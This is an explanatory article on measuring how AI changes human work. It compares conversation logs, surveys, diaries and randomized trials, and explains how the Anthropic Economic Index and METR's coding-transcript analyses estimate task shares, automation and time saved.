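# Telemetry versus self-report as evidence about how AI changes human work

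## What is being measured, and by which methods

Telemetry and self-report are the two main kinds of evidence about how artificial intelligence changes human work. Telemetry is the records that software makes automatically as people use it, such as stored conversations with a chatbot, keystroke counts or changes merged into a codebase. Self-report is what people say about their own work in a survey, an interview or a diary. Researchers can check both against field experiments, which randomly assign access to AI to people or tasks in ordinary work. Economists use this evidence to estimate productivity, AI companies use it to judge how fast their own research is accelerating, and governments use it to plan for changes in employment. The answers often conflict. Each method covers a different part of the work, and people do not always mean the same thing by "productivity".

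### One report, four records

Suppose an analyst at a consulting firm uses a chatbot to help write a report comparing three companies, and finishes it in two hours. She spends fifty minutes in the chat window, pasting in the companies' accounts, asking for a draft and twice asking for changes. In the other seventy minutes, she reads the accounts herself, calls a colleague about a figure that looks odd, corrects it in her word processor and rewrites the ending.

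The conversation log, the stored text of her exchanges with the chatbot, covers the fifty minutes almost completely. It has her wording, the time of each message and the draft as the chatbot produced it. It doesn't include the phone call or the corrected figure, or show that she threw the ending away. *Matched Starts, Divergent Objects* (2026), a study of one person's scholarly work with one AI system, lists the same gaps. Such a log shows edits to outside documents and the use of other AI systems only if the person mentions or uploads them, and it doesn't record silent work, such as rereading a document or deciding not to ask.

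In December, an analyst's employer sends her a survey about AI tools. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes typical questions for staff at AI companies, including "What percentage speed-up do you experience when using AI tools for this task?" and how many hours a week the tools save. The analyst answers 40 percent to the speed-up question. Her answer can draw on everything she did that year, including phone calls and the afternoons when the chatbot wasted her time. But she has to summarize the year from memory in one number, and she may have an idea of what her employer hopes to hear. That number also doesn't show that she wrote a particular report in two hours one morning in March.

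A diary study asks people to record their activities or feelings repeatedly, close to when they happen. If she takes part in one, she writes that same evening that the report took about two hours, that her colleague saved her from an embarrassing mistake, and that she never checked the third company's figures. The log does not contain that last admission, and by December she will probably have forgotten it. The diary cannot contain anything she failed to notice, such as an error still in the finished report. *TrustmeWatcher* (2026), which describes an application that collects computer activity alongside repeated check-ins during the working day, notes that self-reports become a burden if researchers request them too often. It also warns that measured and self-reported productivity can differ, so neither should stand in for the other.

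In a randomized trial, a random draw decides before she starts whether she may use AI for this report. Suppose the draw allows it. The researchers record her time as two hours, and a reader who does not know which reports had AI help grades the result. The trial combines her report with perhaps several hundred others and yields the average difference between those with AI and those without. It shows little about what she did with the chatbot or why it helped, and it covers only the reports that the firm agreed to include. Trials are also expensive. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, expects them to become more expensive because doing the same tasks without AI will take increasing extra effort.

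### What AI may change

Even time saved can be measured in more than one way. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) contrasts a "stopwatch view", on which time saved is whatever the clock shows, with a "ledger view", which follows each piece of work until someone uses it and includes the errors left in it. In the paper's example, two analysts use the same AI to write a one-page brief that takes ninety minutes by hand. One checks the draft against the companies' filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in thirty-four minutes. The other accepts the draft as it is and finishes in six. The second analyst saved more time by the clock, but the brief goes to its readers with two wrong figures, errors that count under the ledger view.

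Lijo therefore proposes two measures. The first is the share of time saved, 1 − (average T_A ÷ average T_B), where T_A is the time a task takes with AI and T_B is the time without. The second is the excess error rate, which is the probability of a defect in the finished work with AI minus the probability without. When a tool saves time but also lets more errors through, dividing the minutes saved per task by the extra defects per task gives the break-even time for fixing a defect. A tool that saves 18 minutes a task and lets through three extra defects per hundred tasks saves time overall only if fixing a defect takes less than 18 ÷ 0.03 = 600 minutes.

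A speed gain is how much faster people do a given set of tasks, while a value gain is how much more valuable their total output becomes. The two differ because people change what they do once some tasks take less time. In a note on task substitution, METR (2026) describes a software engineer who spends an eight-hour day writing four documents and four pull requests (proposed changes to a shared codebase), each taking an hour. AI halves the time for a pull request but doesn't speed up documents. The engineer still spends four hours on each type of work, and now produces four documents and eight pull requests.

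The speed gain depends on whether one times a day's work from before AI or a day's work done with it. The old day's work would now take six hours instead of eight, a gain of 33 percent. The new day's work takes eight hours and would have taken twelve without AI, a gain of 50 percent. The gain in value falls between the two. If value is the square root of documents times pull requests, it rises from 4 to about 5.7, or 41 percent. The figures spread further apart when AI speeds up one kind of task much more than the other. If pull requests that used to take five hours now take one, the gains are 67 percent for the old tasks, 124 percent for value and 200 percent for the new tasks. This ordering assumes that people know where AI helps them and divide their time to get the most value. METR acknowledges that mistaken beliefs about where AI helps could reverse the ordering.

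The tasks at the far end, which METR calls "Cadillac tasks", are ones people do only because AI has made them easy. Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) give an example in *Formal Uplift*, the mathematical companion to the note. One of them began building personal apps when an AI model could produce a working one at the first attempt. The work took minutes instead of months, but the gain in value was modest. He had built almost no such apps before, which suggests that they were worth little to him relative to the effort of making them.

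Skill, expertise and dependence concern the analyst herself rather than her reports. Skill is what she can do unaided. Expertise is the broader knowledge and judgment in a field that let her tell a sound report from one that merely reads well, and it takes longer to build. Dependence means that her performance, or her willingness to work, falls when she loses access to the AI. Suppose that before she had a chatbot she needed five hours for such a report. If the chatbot goes down and she needs five hours again, she depends on it for speed but has lost no skill. If she now needs six, she has lost some skill. If she could still do it in five but puts it off until the chatbot is back, she is dependent even though her skill is intact.

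These outcomes can move in opposite directions, sometimes for the same reason. If the chatbot takes over the work through which analysts learn to read accounts, that would save time this month but could leave them with less expertise over several years. It could also free the analyst to practise something harder. The two hours recorded are consistent with either result.

### The missing comparison

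None of the four records shows how long the same report would have taken the analyst that morning without AI, which is needed to calculate how much time she saved. *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Generalized Causal Inference* (Shadish, Cook and Campbell, 2002), a textbook on research design, calls this the counterfactual. It defines an effect as the difference between what did happen and what would have happened.

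Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called this difficulty the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. Y_t is the outcome under treatment (here, hours spent on a report with AI), and Y_c is the outcome under the control condition (hours without it). The effect on one report is Y_t − Y_c, but nobody can observe both terms for the same report. The analyst could write it again without the chatbot, but she would already know the accounts. In Holland's example, people who flick a light switch feel sure of its effect because they assume nothing else in the room changed in that second. We can't make that assumption for a fourth grader who has spent a year on a new arithmetic program, and writing a report is closer to that case.

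Researchers can get around this problem statistically by estimating the average effect instead of the effect in a single case. The average of Y_t − Y_c over many reports equals the average of Y_t minus the average of Y_c, so researchers can estimate the two averages from different reports. The estimate is only as good as the match between the two groups of reports. If analysts chose when to use the chatbot, they might reserve it for routine reports, and the reports with AI would look quick even if AI had no effect. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average, including in ways researchers did not record.

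The trial cannot measure the time saved on any one report. Lijo adds that when each task is done only once, with or without AI, the data give only upper and lower bounds on the share of tasks that AI sped up. An average saving of an hour could mean that AI saved an hour on every report, or that it saved a lot of time on some and lost time on the rest.

Surveys ask respondents to imagine the counterfactual. METR's survey, for example, asks how many months it would have taken, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's. This is hard to know about one's own work, and developers in an earlier METR trial misjudged even their own speed by a wide margin. Conversation logs contain no counterfactual, so a person or an AI model has to estimate it.

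### Three kinds of validity

A trial can get the comparison right and still mislead. In *Statistical Conclusion Validity and Internal Validity*, a chapter of the same textbook, Shadish, Cook and Campbell (2002) use "validity" to mean the approximate truth of an inference, and they insist that it is a property of the inference, never of the method. Internal validity concerns whether AI, rather than something else, caused the difference between the groups. Random assignment helps a great deal here, though it can still fail, for instance if the analysts without AI drop out of the study. External validity concerns whether the result would hold for other people, in other settings, or with another tool. Randomizing often makes this harder to achieve, because few firms will let researchers randomly assign how their staff work, and those that will may be unusual.

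Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures the thing it is named after. It is especially hard to establish for words like "dependence", which everyone uses and few define. *Position* (2025), a paper on evaluating generative AI, adapts a scheme from the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier that moves from a loose background concept to an explicit definition, an instrument, and finally measurements. For dependence, the background concept is something like leaning on AI too much. The explicit definition might be a fall in performance when the AI is taken away. A fitting instrument would be a day without the chatbot on which the firm times everyone's reports, and the measurement would be five hours instead of two. A researcher who counts the analyst's messages per day and calls the total "dependence" has skipped the definition and the choice of an instrument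 to fit it. The analyst may send forty messages because she cannot work without the chatbot, or because it is good and she is busy. Writing out the steps also helps people who disagree see whether they are arguing about the definition or the instrument.

### Bias, noise and sample size

How far a given number is off has a simple model:

reported value = true value + bias + noise

Noise is the part of measurement error that varies unpredictably from one measurement to the next. JCGM, the committee behind the international vocabulary of measurement, notes that the expected value of noise is generally assumed to be zero, which means that overshoots and undershoots cancel over many repetitions. Bias is the systematic part of the error, which shifts each measurement in the same direction and so does not cancel.

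Suppose a firm's employees actually save three hours a week with AI but report five on average, and individual answers have a standard deviation of four hours. If people answer independently, the standard error of the average is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of respondents. With 100 respondents it is 4 ÷ √100 = 0.4 hours, and with 10,000 it is 0.04. The bias is two hours in both cases, but a reader who looks only at the margin of error will trust the larger survey more.

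A large survey can be less accurate than a much smaller one. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three surveys with official counts of first COVID-19 vaccinations. By May 2021, a survey of Facebook users with about 250,000 responses a week overestimated uptake by 17 percentage points, while a much more carefully recruited panel of about 1,000 people tracked the official figure well. At its worst, the large survey was about as accurate as a simple random sample of ten people.

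In their account, the error is the product of three things: how strongly being in the data correlates with a person's answer, how much answers vary across the population, and √((N − n) ÷ n), where n is the number of respondents and N the size of the population. A large n helps with this kind of bias only as it approaches N, and 250,000 is a small fraction of US adults. Even reaching everyone would not correct misreporting. A biased survey can still measure change accurately if its bias is constant, because the bias drops out when one year is subtracted from another. But the large survey's error grew from a few percentage points in January to 17 in May.

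Logs provide the largest samples in this field, but they have errors of their own. *TED-On* (Sen, Flöck and colleagues, 2019) catalogs these errors for digital traces, using a framework modeled on the one for surveys. Survey errors arise when people misremember, give answers that make them look good, or don't respond. The first two problems largely don't affect logs, since people seldom know that a researcher will study what they type. But what they type wasn't written to answer the researcher's question. A log from one chatbot also leaves out people who use another, and anything an analyst does on her own phone. Searching the log can introduce further errors. For example, a search for "report" will return a message reporting a broken boiler but miss an analyst's request to "compare these three companies". Software then usually has to sort the conversations into kinds of work, because there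 are too many for people to read. If it systematically files financial analysis under "writing", adding more conversations will make the estimated shares look more precise without correcting the error.

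## How conversation logs become statistics about work

AI companies use language models to analyze users' conversations and publish only totals, because there are too many conversations for people to read and most users would not want strangers reading them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described its tool for this, Clio, in December 2024. Since early 2025 it has used Clio (now called Anthropic Insights) to produce the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on what people use Claude for. Turning conversations into a published percentage takes several steps, and each involves a choice that can change the result.

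### From a chat to a percentage

Researchers start by sampling conversations. *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025), the first Economic Index paper, matched one million conversations to occupational tasks. The conversations came from people on Claude's free and individual paid plans during seven-day windows in December 2024 and January 2025. The September 2025 edition added business customers, using records from Anthropic's API, which companies use to build Claude into their own software. *Economic primitives* (Anthropic, 2026), the January 2026 edition, sampled a million consumer conversations and a million API records.

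A single week can be unrepresentative. Coursework fell from 19 percent of conversations on Claude.ai, the consumer chat site, in November 2025 to 12 percent in February 2026. In *Learning curves*, the March 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) attributes some of that drop to students who were on winter break during the February sample. For the June 2026 edition, the company began sampling conversations every day and found that personal use rises from about 35 percent of conversations on weekdays to just under 50 percent on weekends. Tax questions were eight times as common on April 14, the day before the US tax deadline, as on an average day in May.

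Clio then uses a language model to answer a fixed set of questions about each conversation, such as what task the user wants done (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024). For the analyst in the consulting firm, the answer might be "compare the finances of three companies and draft a report". The prompt includes an instruction to omit private information, so the answer should leave out the companies' names. Ordinary software counts simpler things, such as the number of messages. Software also converts each of the model's answers into a list of numbers that represents its meaning (an embedding) and groups answers whose numbers are close together. Another model then writes a title and a short description for each group.

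Clio discards any group with too few conversations or too few accounts, and a final model removes groups whose descriptions still contain private information. Researchers see only the descriptions and counts of the remaining groups. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) showed on a local copy of Clio that private details can still get past these safeguards, and they dispute that Anthropic's later privacy audit rules out such leaks.

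Groups that form this way can reveal uses nobody expected, but they don't match the categories in employment statistics. To compare the two, researchers need a fixed list of tasks, and most use O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that breaks about a thousand occupations into nearly 20,000 tasks. Handa and colleagues arranged the tasks in a tree, and the model sorts each conversation from a broad branch down to a single task. Each task belongs to an occupation and each occupation to a larger category, so researchers can add up the conversations at either level. Computer and mathematical occupations accounted for 37.2 percent of conversations, and arts, design, entertainment, sports and media for 10.3 percent.

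The analyst's conversation would count once, perhaps under financial analysis, although she also used it for writing. Handa and colleagues got very similar results when they let a conversation match several tasks. In *Working with AI* (2025), Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues used multiple matches as their standard method. They matched conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot from January to September 2024 to 332 broader work activities that recur across occupations. On average, a conversation matched about three activities the user was trying to do and six the AI did, and they split each conversation's weight equally among its matches.

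Tasks with too little use are left out of the published statistics. The first Economic Index paper included a task only if it appeared in at least 15 conversations from at least five accounts. This threshold protects users and removes flukes, but a task with "no use" may have been too rare to meet it. In a sample of one million conversations, 15 is 0.0015 percent. With the same threshold, a sample of ten million would include rarer tasks and make AI use seem to have spread, even if nobody had changed what they did. Under the original threshold, about 36 percent of occupations showed use in at least a quarter of their tasks, and only 4 percent in at least three quarters. The share showing use in at least a quarter had reached about 49 percent by the January 2026 edition, but that figure is cumulative across editions, so it cannot fall.

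Tomlinson and colleagues set their threshold as a share, 0.05 percent of activity, which does not loosen as the sample grows. They then give each occupation an "AI applicability score":

score = sum over activities above the threshold of (completion rate × scope share × importance)

The completion rate is how often the AI finished the user's task. The scope share is how often it could handle at least a moderate part of the activity, and importance is the activity's weight within the occupation. Media and communication workers score 0.38, and forest and conservation workers score 0.03. The ranking changes little with the threshold, but the scores depend heavily on it, so 0.38 does not mean AI can do 38 percent of the job.

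The Economic Index publishes shares, and a share can fall while the activity behind it grows. Between August 2025 and February 2026, the share of computer and mathematical tasks fell by 18 percent on Claude.ai but rose by 14 percent in the API data, which includes much of the traffic from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic describes this as coding work migrating from Claude.ai to the API. Someone who saw only the Claude.ai figures might conclude that programmers were losing interest.

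### Which conversations are work, and what they produce

A conversation can match an occupational task without being part of anyone's job. Handa and colleagues point out that some questions about nutrition come from dietitians and others from people who want to eat better. To separate these uses, the January 2026 edition had Claude label each conversation as work, coursework or personal. Claude labeled 46 percent of the Claude.ai conversations from November 2025 as work, 19 percent as coursework and 35 percent as personal.

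The same edition added four other kinds of measure. The first is task complexity, including an estimate of how long the task would take a person without AI. The second is skill, which covers the years of schooling needed to understand the prompt and the reply, and whether the user could have done the task alone. The third is how much Claude decided for itself, and the fourth is whether it succeeded. Anthropic reports a success rate of 67 percent on Claude.ai, but Claude judged this itself from the transcript, so the rate doesn't change if the analyst's client later finds an error in the report.

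In June 2026 Anthropic also began labeling what each conversation produces, using more than 30 categories. It found an output in 93 percent of chats and sessions with Cowork, its agent for general tasks. Explanations made up 17 percent, documents and reports 15 percent, and guidance 11 percent. These labels are easier to relate to a job than O\*NET tasks such as "analyzing information", because firms sell outputs such as reports. But they don't show whether an output was for work, so the work label is still necessary. Among conversations that produced a plan or strategy, 44 percent were for work and 49 percent were personal, with many of the personal ones producing travel itineraries and workout schedules.

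### Automation and augmentation

The Economic Index also labels how people work with Claude. A model assigns each conversation to one of five patterns, two of which count as automation. In a "directive" conversation, the user hands over a task with little further exchange. In a "feedback loop", the user mainly reports back what happened, for instance by pasting in successive error messages. The other three patterns count as augmentation. In "task iteration", the user and AI refine something together; in "learning", the user asks for an explanation; and in "validation", the user asks for a check on their own work. Outside economists have used these labels to study the labor market.

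Anthropic gives these shares for Claude.ai, with the August totals worked out from the changes it reports:

| Sample | Directive | All automation | All augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 27% | 41% | 56% |
| August 2025 | 39% | 49% | 47% |
| November 2025 | 32% | 45% | 52% |

The rows add up to less than 100 percent because some conversations fit none of the patterns. Anthropic suggests that new features, such as file creation and memory, may have encouraged more collaboration in the autumn. Augmentation rose slightly again in February 2026.

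Augmentation and automation are sometimes hard to tell apart, as two examples show. Handa and colleagues illustrate task iteration, which counts as augmentation, with a user who gets a draft marketing strategy and then asks for some concrete metrics. The June 2026 edition illustrates a feedback loop, which counts as automation, with a user who has Claude edit an email and then asks for a more casual version.

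A deeper problem is that people read the label as a description of the work, when it describes only the chat. The analyst asked for a draft and twice asked for changes, so her conversation would probably count as task iteration. If she had instead taken the first draft and spent an hour rewriting it in her word processor, the conversation would count as directive, and therefore as "automation", although she would have done more of the writing herself. Handa and colleagues acknowledge this and think the true share of augmentation may be higher than they measured. But the label can also err in the other direction, because a conversation in which the user asks for two cosmetic changes and sends the result off unread counts as augmentation.

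Anthropic now rates autonomy separately from automation, on a scale from 1 to 5. A request to translate a paragraph into French is highly automated, because the user does nothing more, but it leaves Claude few decisions to make. Tomlinson and colleagues label both what the user is trying to do and what the AI does, instead of sorting conversations into two categories. In 40 percent of conversations, the two sets of activities don't overlap. For example, an analyst might be evaluating companies while the AI explains accounts to her. In their interpretation, workers are more likely to delegate tasks if their occupation's activities appear mostly on the AI's side, and more likely to get help with them if those activities appear mostly on the user's side.

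### How good the labels are

Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial chats with known topics, and Clio put 94 percent of them in the right category, against 5 percent for guessing. Real conversations are messier. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) cites an earlier manual check in which about 3 percent of conversations did not clearly fit their group's description, and it estimates that roughly 10 percent of Claude.ai conversations span several topics. It also warns against citing the accuracy figures for Claude's judgments of its own behavior or a user's emotions, because the original tests covered only topics.

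If a question requires an answer for every conversation, the model will supply one even when the conversation contains no evidence for it. In an example from the appendix, a researcher asks about users' attitudes to running. Claude might conclude that someone dislikes running because they asked for book recommendations, which suggests that they prefer sedentary activities. Similarly, if the question is what went wrong in each conversation, the model will report a problem in nearly all of them unless "nothing" is a permitted answer.

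Such errors are hard to catch because privacy protection prevents anyone from reading the chats. In 2026, Anthropic let three outside research groups design their own studies. The groups first tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of AI conversations. WildChat contains more casual and creative use than Claude's traffic, and some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on Claude's data. For the measures it added in January 2026, Anthropic compared Claude's labels with a human researcher's on a small set of transcripts that users had submitted with feedback. It was looking for "directional accuracy", meaning that harder tasks should get higher scores even if the scores themselves are inaccurate.

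Tomlinson and colleagues had people label 195 conversations and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two labelers agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was about 0.51 between two people and about 0.40 between a person and the model. Raw agreement was well over 90 percent, but that is easy to reach when most of the 332 activities are absent from any given conversation. People often disagreed about where one activity ended and another began. In a separate test on WildChat, which asked whether the AI had completed the user's task, kappa was only 0.25 even between people.

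If researchers know how often a label is wrong, they can correct a published share. Two error rates matter. Sensitivity is the proportion of truly automated conversations that the model labels automated. Specificity is the proportion of all other conversations that it correctly labels as not automated. The observed share mixes true hits with false alarms:

observed share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

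Solving for the true share gives

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose, using invented values, that the model labels 50 percent of conversations automated, with a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.80. The true share is then (0.50 + 0.80 − 1) ÷ (0.85 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.30 ÷ 0.65, or about 46 percent. The correction is small because the false positives and false negatives nearly cancel. With a specificity of 0.70, the correction would be large, giving a true share of about 36 percent.

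Correcting the measured share of automated conversations requires error rates that researchers can only estimate from conversations labeled by hand. If they used 100 truly automated conversations and 100 others, the standard error of the corrected share would be about four percentage points. The sampling error from a million conversations is less than a tenth of a point. A few hundred more hand labels would therefore reduce the total error a good deal, while another million conversations would barely change it.

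The formula also assumes that the error rates stay the same, which is a problem for measuring trends. Between the August and November 2025 samples, Anthropic switched its labeling model from Claude Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5, and the automation share fell by four points. In the invented example, a new model with a specificity of 0.87 instead of 0.80 would lower the observed share from 50 to 46 percent even if behavior didn't change. Anthropic has found that switching models has modest effects, and its explanation of the fall may well be right, but a modest effect could also account for four points. Running both models on the same sample would separate the two explanations.

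One pair of error rates won't work for every comparison either. If the model detects automation more reliably in coding than in writing, programmers will seem to automate more than copywriters even if they don't. The correction also requires correct labels to compare the model's labels with. If two careful people disagree about whether a conversation was a feedback loop or task iteration, the definitions need to be clearer before the correction can help.

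### What a count of conversations misses

Most claims about work are about people, but even perfect labels would only describe conversations. Suppose ten analysts use Claude in one week. One has 91 short conversations that count as automation, and the other nine have one long collaborative conversation each. Then 91 percent of the conversations are automated, even though 90 percent of the analysts automated nothing. Handa and colleagues checked for this in their task data and found similar results whether they counted conversations or accounts.

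Trends can mislead in the same way. In the Bing Copilot data, the number of user goals needed to account for three quarters of all activity rose from 20 to 28 in nine months, most likely because new users brought different tasks, not because each person found more uses. Tomlinson and colleagues cite another analysis of the same product and period in which individual users narrowed their range of tasks over time.

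The occupation in these statistics is also a guess based on the task. When Anthropic surveyed Claude users in 2026, managers made up 23 percent of respondents, but management tasks accounted for only 4 percent of sessions. Anthropic thinks managers use Claude for things other than managing. A manager who asks for help with a spreadsheet formula would add to the total for another occupation. The published shares therefore show which occupations' tasks people bring to Claude, and turning them into rates of AI use among managers or programmers requires a further assumption.

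Conversation logs don't show what happens after the chat. In the 2026 pilot with outside researchers, Stanford's Social and Language Technologies Lab found that people usually adapted Claude's output instead of using it verbatim. But a label for how people used the output can be based only on what they type or paste back into the conversation.

Each company also has only its own logs. Tomlinson and colleagues note that people use ChatGPT more for writing, while Claude's users lean toward coding and mathematics. Studies of ChatGPT conversations, such as OpenAI's *How People Use ChatGPT*, have adopted Microsoft's approach of classifying by work activity, and Google's AI & Economy ATLAS maps use of its Gemini models to O\*NET. Similar categories make the studies easier to compare, but the studies can't be combined to show how one person uses AI across their work. An analyst who drafts in ChatGPT,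 checks figures in Claude and summarizes meetings in Copilot appears in the logs as three separate light users. The products also change. Microsoft's original data came from a free consumer chatbot in 2024, while a follow-up by Counts and colleagues uses data from early 2026 on M365 Copilot, the version built into Microsoft's office software.

The method works least well for agents, because their work no longer comes in units that resemble a chat. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, interactive AI agents at the company were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. In the API data used for the Economic Index, each record is a single prompt and response, with no link to earlier ones. Claude Code splits a programming job into many small calls, and the pipeline labels them as separate tasks. A single repair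 made with Claude Code could therefore count many times, while a long exchange about the same repair on Claude.ai would count once.

Comparing whole sessions avoids that problem but creates another. Among sessions that produce a blog post or article, the median chat or Cowork conversation has 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session has one human prompt. A label based on back-and-forth will classify the Claude Code session as more automated. That classification may be correct, or the user may have written detailed instructions beforehand and edited the post afterward.

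Counting sessions also gives a request for a recipe the same weight as several hours of work by an agent. One alternative is to weight sessions by tokens, the units of text that a model processes and generates. In the June 2026 data on work conversations, building an app takes more than three times as many tokens as the median conversation, and a typical explanation takes about a fifth as many as the median. Weighting by tokens would therefore count one app as at least fifteen explanations. That is a reasonable way to measure computing, but it is doubtful that the app represents fifteen times as much work.

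## Estimating time saved from transcripts and work software

Counts of conversations or tokens don't show how much time anyone saved. Because logs contain no counterfactual, researchers have a language model guess how long each task would have taken without AI, and then divide:

time savings factor = estimated time without AI ÷ time with AI

A factor of 5 means that AI saved 80 percent of the time, since 1 − 1/5 = 0.8.

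### Guessing both times from a chat

Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) used Claude to estimate the time saved in 100,000 Claude.ai conversations. Claude read each transcript and estimated how many hours a competent professional with the right background would need to do the same work. It also estimated how many minutes the user had spent, based on factors such as the number of messages and realistic reading and typing speeds. The reported savings therefore compare two estimates, not measured times. By these estimates, the average task would have taken about 1.4 hours without AI, and Claude cut the time by about 80 percent. Savings ranged from 20 percent for checking diagnostic images, which experts already do quickly, to about 95 percent for compiling information from reports.

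Anthropic found that Claude's time estimates changed little when the prompt was reworded. To test their accuracy, it gave Claude only the titles and descriptions of 1,000 software tasks whose real durations developers had tracked. Claude's estimates had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the tracked times, compared with 0.50 for the developers' own estimates. Claude was almost as good as the developers at ranking tasks by length, but it overestimated short tasks and underestimated long ones. Anthropic did not run a comparable test of Claude's estimates of the minutes users spent.

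Those guesses may be inaccurate. *AgentTime* (2026) asked three recent models how long their own finished runs had taken. Without timestamps and other clues, they were typically off by a factor of 2.6 to 5.4, or 2 or less if runs on a set of science questions are excluded. Estimating a person's working time from a transcript is a different task, but it also requires inferring a duration from text.

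Work outside the chat is a bigger problem. Suppose Claude correctly guesses that the consulting analyst's report would have taken five hours by hand and that she spent fifty minutes in the chat. The factor is 6, a saving of 83 percent. But the report took her two hours in total, so the true factor is 2.5 and the true saving 60 percent. The prompt tells Claude to allow for relevant work done elsewhere, but the transcript doesn't include her phone call. Anthropic acknowledges that its figures probably overstate the savings for this reason. Checking alone can limit the gain. Lijo calculates that GPT-5 can speed up the work in GDPval, a set of professional tasks, by at most 3.6 times if a person reviews every output.

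Anthropic also extrapolated these savings to the whole US economy and estimated an extra 1.8 percent of labor productivity growth a year for a decade. In METR's reconstruction, people regularly use Claude for tasks that make up about 11 percent of the wage bill, and a fivefold speedup on those tasks yields just under 18 percent over the ten years (0.11 × ln 5). METR objects that the calculation extends this speedup from the particular requests people bring to Claude to everything in the same O\*NET category. Someone who translates a paragraph five times faster with Claude may not translate everything that much faster. The original calculation also left out failed tasks. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that Anthropic's forecast fell by roughly half when the company took them into account in January 2026.

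### METR's coding transcripts

In February 2026, Amy Deng of METR used the same ratio for coding, but measured the time with AI instead of guessing it. The data were 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of METR's technical staff produced in January. Deng divided each day into ten-minute windows and counted those in which the person typed at least one message. A window counted once even if the person was directing several agents. The measure is still coarse, because a message that takes twenty seconds to type counts as ten minutes, and half an hour spent reading the agent's code without sending a message may not count at all.

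One model summarized each transcript but kept the code changes. A second model, GPT-5, then estimated how long an experienced engineer who knew the project would need to produce the successful output without AI. Deng told it to exclude work that the user rejected or abandoned, time spent setting up agents, and fixes for trivial bugs that the agent had introduced. Otherwise, an agent that made a mistake and then fixed it would seem to have saved more time than one that got it right the first time.

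| Staff member | Time savings factor | Hours a day with Claude Code | Average main agents running | Active days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11.6 | 11.3 | 2.3 | 26 |
| B | 6.3 | 4.1 | 1.5 | 19 |
| C | 5.1 | 3.9 | 1.4 | 18 |
| D | 3.9 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 11 |
| E | 3.3 | 3.0 | 1.2 | 20 |
| F | 3.2 | 3.2 | 1.3 | 20 |
| G | 2.1 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 11 |

Allowing for day-to-day variation, the factors range from about 1.5 to 13. Staff member A wrote detailed plans that sometimes let agents run alone for one to three hours, and started other sessions in the meantime. A's highest factor for a single transcript was 196. In that transcript, A used two messages to ask an agent to evaluate 23 software tools against a specification, which the judge estimated would take a person 785 minutes. Few people would probably spend thirteen hours doing that by hand.

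Deng compared the judge's estimates with 34 human ones. Four staff members estimated times for 26 of their own transcripts, and another estimated eight from the resulting pull requests and issues. The judge's estimates correlated strongly with the human ones (0.83 on a log scale), but a correlation can't show whether the judge's estimates are too high overall, because doubling all of them leaves it unchanged. On average, they were within a factor of two or three of the human estimates, and they were usually higher. One likely reason is that staff are faster than a generic "experienced engineer" at the work they specialize in. Another is that the judge was given one transcript at a time, so it could miss that a session was a second attempt after a failed one. When several staff members estimated their own speedup for a few days, every answer was below the speedup factor from the transcripts.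 Deng therefore treats the transcript factors as a soft upper bound.

The human estimates are guesses too, because there is no independent record of how long the same work would have taken without AI. Researchers can check some other labels against such a record. In more than 90 percent of the sessions that a model labeled as creating or changing code, Anthropic found code changes in the telemetry.

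Epoch AI, a research group, adapted METR's method to 7,524 merged pull requests from the public repository of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It used three models to estimate how long each pull request would have taken without assistance. Their rankings of the pull requests by size were very similar, but for the median pull request the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. The method is therefore better for tracking changes in the amount of work than for measuring the amount itself. Among 41 core contributors, the share of working days with output that would have taken more than 24 hours without assistance rose from 2 percent in the second quarter of 2025 to 8 percent a year later.

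### From a task to a whole day

Even a correct factor covers only the tasks people give to AI. In METR's example, a researcher codes with Claude Code for four hours and spends four hours in meetings. If the factor is 4, the coding would have taken sixteen hours by hand, and the meetings would still have taken four. The eight-hour day therefore contains twenty hours of work, and the factor for the whole day is 20 ÷ 8 = 2.5. In general,

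whole-day factor = s × f + (1 − s)

where s is the share of the day spent working with AI and f is the factor for that work. On an eight-hour day with no speedup elsewhere, staff member B's 6.3 would become about 3.7, and G's 2.1 would become about 1.2. AI could also speed up the rest of the day, for instance through a chatbot, and then the result would be higher.

The calculation still assumes that all of the coding was worth doing. In the METR sample, one staff member would not have attempted 3.5 of eight pull requests without AI, and these made up about 47 percent of the estimated time. If half of the researcher's coding output is also work they would not have attempted without AI, and it is valued at zero, eight of the sixteen hours remain and the whole-day factor falls to (8 + 4) ÷ 8 = 1.5.

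Zero is probably too low. Kwa (2026), also at METR, points out that people chose to spend time on these extras when they could have written useful code by hand, which implies a minimum value for the extras. In the example, the extras took two of the researcher's four coding hours. If they were worth at least two hours of ordinary coding, the factor is at least (8 + 2 + 4) ÷ 8 = 1.75. This assumes that people spend their time where it is most valuable, and Kwa concedes that some may code with AI because it is fun.

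The judge's error matters just as much. If its estimates were twice too high, which is within the range METR found, the true coding factor would be 2 and the output would be worth eight hours by hand. If half of that output is worthless, the day contains four hours of useful coding and four hours of other work, which is no gain over an ordinary eight-hour day. A reported fourfold speedup on coding tasks could therefore mean anything from no speedup to a 2.5-fold speedup over the whole day, even if the time measurements are accurate.

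### Counting merged code

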